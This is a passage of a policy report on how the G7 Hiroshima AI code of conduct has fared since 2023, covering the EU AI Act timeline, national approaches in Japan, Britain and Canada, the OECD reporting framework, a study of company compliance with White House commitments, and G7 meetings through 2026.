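The EU endorsed the code while preparing to go well beyond it with the AI Act. On the day of the agreement, the European Commission said the code would "complement, at international level, the legally binding rules" of the Act. Von der Leyen urged developers to sign the code as soon as possible and in the same statement called the EU a "regulatory frontrunner".

Earlier that month Věra Jourová, a senior member of the Commission, had told a forum in Kyoto that a code of conduct would act as a bridge until regulation was in place, according to a Reuters report by Foo (2023). This resembles the American position that voluntary promises should come first and law later. But the Commission had proposed its law in 2021 and expected to finish it soon, while Biden was asking for legislation that Congress might never pass.

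The EU published the final AI Act in July 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes a risk-based system with four levels. The law bans some practices, such as social scoring. It sets strict rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or marks exams. Some other systems have transparency duties, and most have none. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. These models are also the main subject of the G7 code.

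The law is only partly in force. The main dates, from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), are:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, without fines for their providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material |
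| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The last two dates are later than the EU first planned. The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) shows that member governments approved the delay on 29 June 2026, in an amending law that also added the ban on sexual images. European standards bodies had twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that would help companies comply. In the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence*, the governments also said they wanted a more competitive Europe and greater legal certainty. Fick had made similar complaints about the burden on business in 2023, and American officials were still making them in 2026. But the missed deadlines would explain much of the delay even without American pressure, and the EU kept the rules binding.

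France, Germany and Italy are EU members, so three of the seven countries that endorsed the voluntary code now have a binding AI law, the EU's AI Act. This did not breach their G7 commitments, because the G7 had left each member free to legislate. Their conduct is consistent with agreeing on what a responsible developer should do, but not with agreeing that voluntary rules are enough. The AI Act is not evidence that the code failed, since the European Commission had proposed the law two years before the code existed.

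The EU still takes part in the Hiroshima process even though it now has enforceable rules for advanced models, so "complement" has also turned out to be a better description than "bridge".

### Japan, Britain and Canada

Japan has stayed closest to the voluntary approach. Foo reported in 2023 that Japan preferred lighter rules than the EU's in order to help its economy, and the AI promotion law its parliament passed in May 2025 contains no penalties for developers. The Japanese government has put more effort into spreading the G7 process abroad. It supports a Friends Group of governments that share the aims of the process, and by August 2026 the group had 69 countries and the EU as members.

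In July 2024 Britain's new government said it would seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but no such law is in force. In the meantime it has worked through partnerships, including one on AI security that it renewed with Canada in October 2026 (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026)). Fick's remark in 2023 that Britain was leaning towards the American model has proved right so far, at least on legislation.

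Canada had a voluntary code for generative AI. Its government proposed a binding law in 2022, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. In September 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The G7 code encourages outside testing but creates no body to carry it out.

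Canada and France also signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November 2026, along with Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The text, published by the Prime Minister of Canada as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists the Hiroshima process among the efforts that laid the groundwork. The signatories went beyond the code by calling for a clear and predictable regulatory framework and promising "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" under the oversight of national authorities, with independent evaluation.

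Four of the companies that had made promises to the White House also signed: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other five G7 countries were not on the list that Canada published that day. Their absence is weak evidence of disagreement, because the list was still open and governments stay out of declarations for many reasons. The text is better evidence that two G7 governments, one bound by the AI Act and one with no comparable law, now think developers need outside supervision.

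### The reporting framework

The G7 had promised monitoring tools, and a reporting framework opened in February 2025 to fill that role. AI developers answer questions about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes the answers on its website. The reports are voluntary, and their common format is meant to let readers compare them.

Participation is voluntary, and developers write their own answers. A published report is therefore evidence that a company was willing to describe its practices under the code's headings. It doesn't show that an outsider has confirmed the description, or that the company changed anything because of the code. A laboratory that already tested its models for dangerous abilities could write up its existing tests.

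Nineteen organisations filed reports in the first round, in April 2025. By 2 October 2026 the OECD had published answers from 31 under a revised version of the reporting framework, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*, an article on a Japanese news site. Seven were Japanese companies in each round, so the net increase came from other organisations. The total counts organisations that train frontier models and those that adapt other people's models equally, so it shows little about how much of the most advanced work the reports cover.

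In their declaration of 29 May 2026, the G7's digital ministers called the revised version a key platform for bringing approaches to risk assessment and reporting closer together, and pointed to "significantly broader private sector engagement" (G7, 2026). Growth from 19 to 31 organisations supports that claim, though the base was low. The ministers credited the Italian and Canadian presidencies of 2024 and 2025 with advancing the framework. The G7 had therefore built a working institution around the code and continued it after Biden left office.

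### Whether companies kept their promises to the White House

The most detailed evidence about company conduct concerns the July commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies that had signed up. They used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models and whether it reported the models' limitations.

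The researchers then searched for documents that each company had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met, and no point if the documents were inadequate or the researchers found none. They made 480 judgements across the sixteen companies.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, although Apple had joined only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers, each with at least 60%, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six had signed in July 2023 and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. They may have scored well because they took the promises more seriously, or because they build the most advanced models and already published a lot about them.

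The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. The three indicators were cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Together, the sixteen companies earned about eight of a possible 48 points. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, earned none.

The eleven companies may have protected their models despite these low scores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish what they were doing. A company may keep its security measures private to avoid helping thieves, and may not be free to reveal what it has told a government. Some of the sixteen companies hardly develop models, so the promise to protect weights had little relevance to them.

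The method can also overrate companies. The researchers relied on companies' own disclosures, so a company that described a good programme but ran it badly could still earn the point.

Comparing companies also requires care, because the White House changed the terms between July and September. For the seven companies that signed in July, the promises about particular models covered only models beyond the existing frontier. For those that joined in September, the promises covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. A September signatory could therefore have to red-team a model well behind GPT-4, while a July signatory would not.

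The companies had made their promises quickly, and Fick valued that speed. But seventeen months after the first seven signed, the researchers could use public documents to confirm only about half of what they looked for, and nobody had set up a system to check the rest. The study recommends more precise promises and public verification, such as a report from each company six months after signing. Such a report could help show what a company had changed because of its promise, which cannot be determined from the scores.

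The study is only indirect evidence about the G7 code. It does not cover what the G7 added to the July commitments, and its scores predate the reporting framework and everything the companies have released since 2024.

### Washington after Biden

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148. This removed the legal basis for the reporting duty and ended Biden's instruction to the State Department to promote American-style commitments abroad. Wang and colleagues point out that the revocation did not undo the companies' promises. The US had lost its main binding rule for AI developers but kept the voluntary promises, the reverse of the sequence that Harris and Fick had described.

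The new administration was also much less friendly to international agreements on AI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it supported cooperation among like-minded countries but complained that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" or "vague 'codes of conduct'" that did not reflect American values. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* quotes the passage, which does not name the G7 code. The administration may have had other codes in mind, but its tone differed from that of the Biden administration, which had recently presented the G7 code as an achievement.

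Nextgov also reported a more open position from Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs. He said in June 2026 that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but officials were still discussing with other countries how to coordinate on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes, and had not decided how far to go. In the same week Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily let the government review models before release, so his administration was relying on voluntary cooperation at home even as it rejected global frameworks.

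These events show that the Biden administration's account of the code described one administration's policy, which its successor was free to drop. They are not evidence that the code had failed, because Trump revoked the order after winning an election and his officials objected to international governance in general.

### The G7 in 2025 and 2026

The G7 leaders also paid less attention to the code. At the 2025 summit in Canada, they issued a statement on AI and prosperity that was mostly about growth and adoption. In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, Shamir and Khullar (2025) of the research institute RAND Europe criticised the leaders for largely ignoring the governance of the most advanced models. They linked the change to a wider turn towards innovation and competition in both Europe and America.

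*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (Macron, 2026) lists nine statements that the G7 leaders adopted at Evian in June 2026, none of them devoted to AI. Two deal with it in part. The *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (G7, 2026) asks finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, including those for the financial system. The *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (G7, 2026) asks companies to make chatbots safer for children. Neither mentions the Hiroshima process.

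The leaders did discuss frontier models at the summit. Macron said they had agreed to work on a platform where democracies could set common standards and share security information. He traced the G7's earlier work to the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada had backed, and did not mention Hiroshima. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that the leaders also discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Access to these models had become a separate issue for America's allies, and the 2023 code does not address it.

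The process has had more support among ministers. The United States took part in the May 2026 meeting, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026). The Trump administration thus joined a declaration that acknowledged the Hiroshima process and praised its reporting framework. American officials apparently found a voluntary questionnaire acceptable, regardless of their views on global governance.

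The digital ministers met again, online, on 20 October 2026. This time France, which held the presidency, summarised the discussion in a chair's statement, which is weaker evidence of what each government accepted than a joint declaration would be. 春夏冬 reports that the statement covers cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and models that escape human control. It treats the Hiroshima process and the May declaration as the basis for further cooperation, and lists the reporting framework among existing tools governments could use.

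According to the same statement, G7 members needed a coordinated and convergent approach to identifying risks and sharing information about incidents. The ministers considered a dedicated high-level group to improve coordination but did not decide to create one. Fick had named convergence as the next step in November 2023, and the ministers were still discussing how to achieve it three years later.
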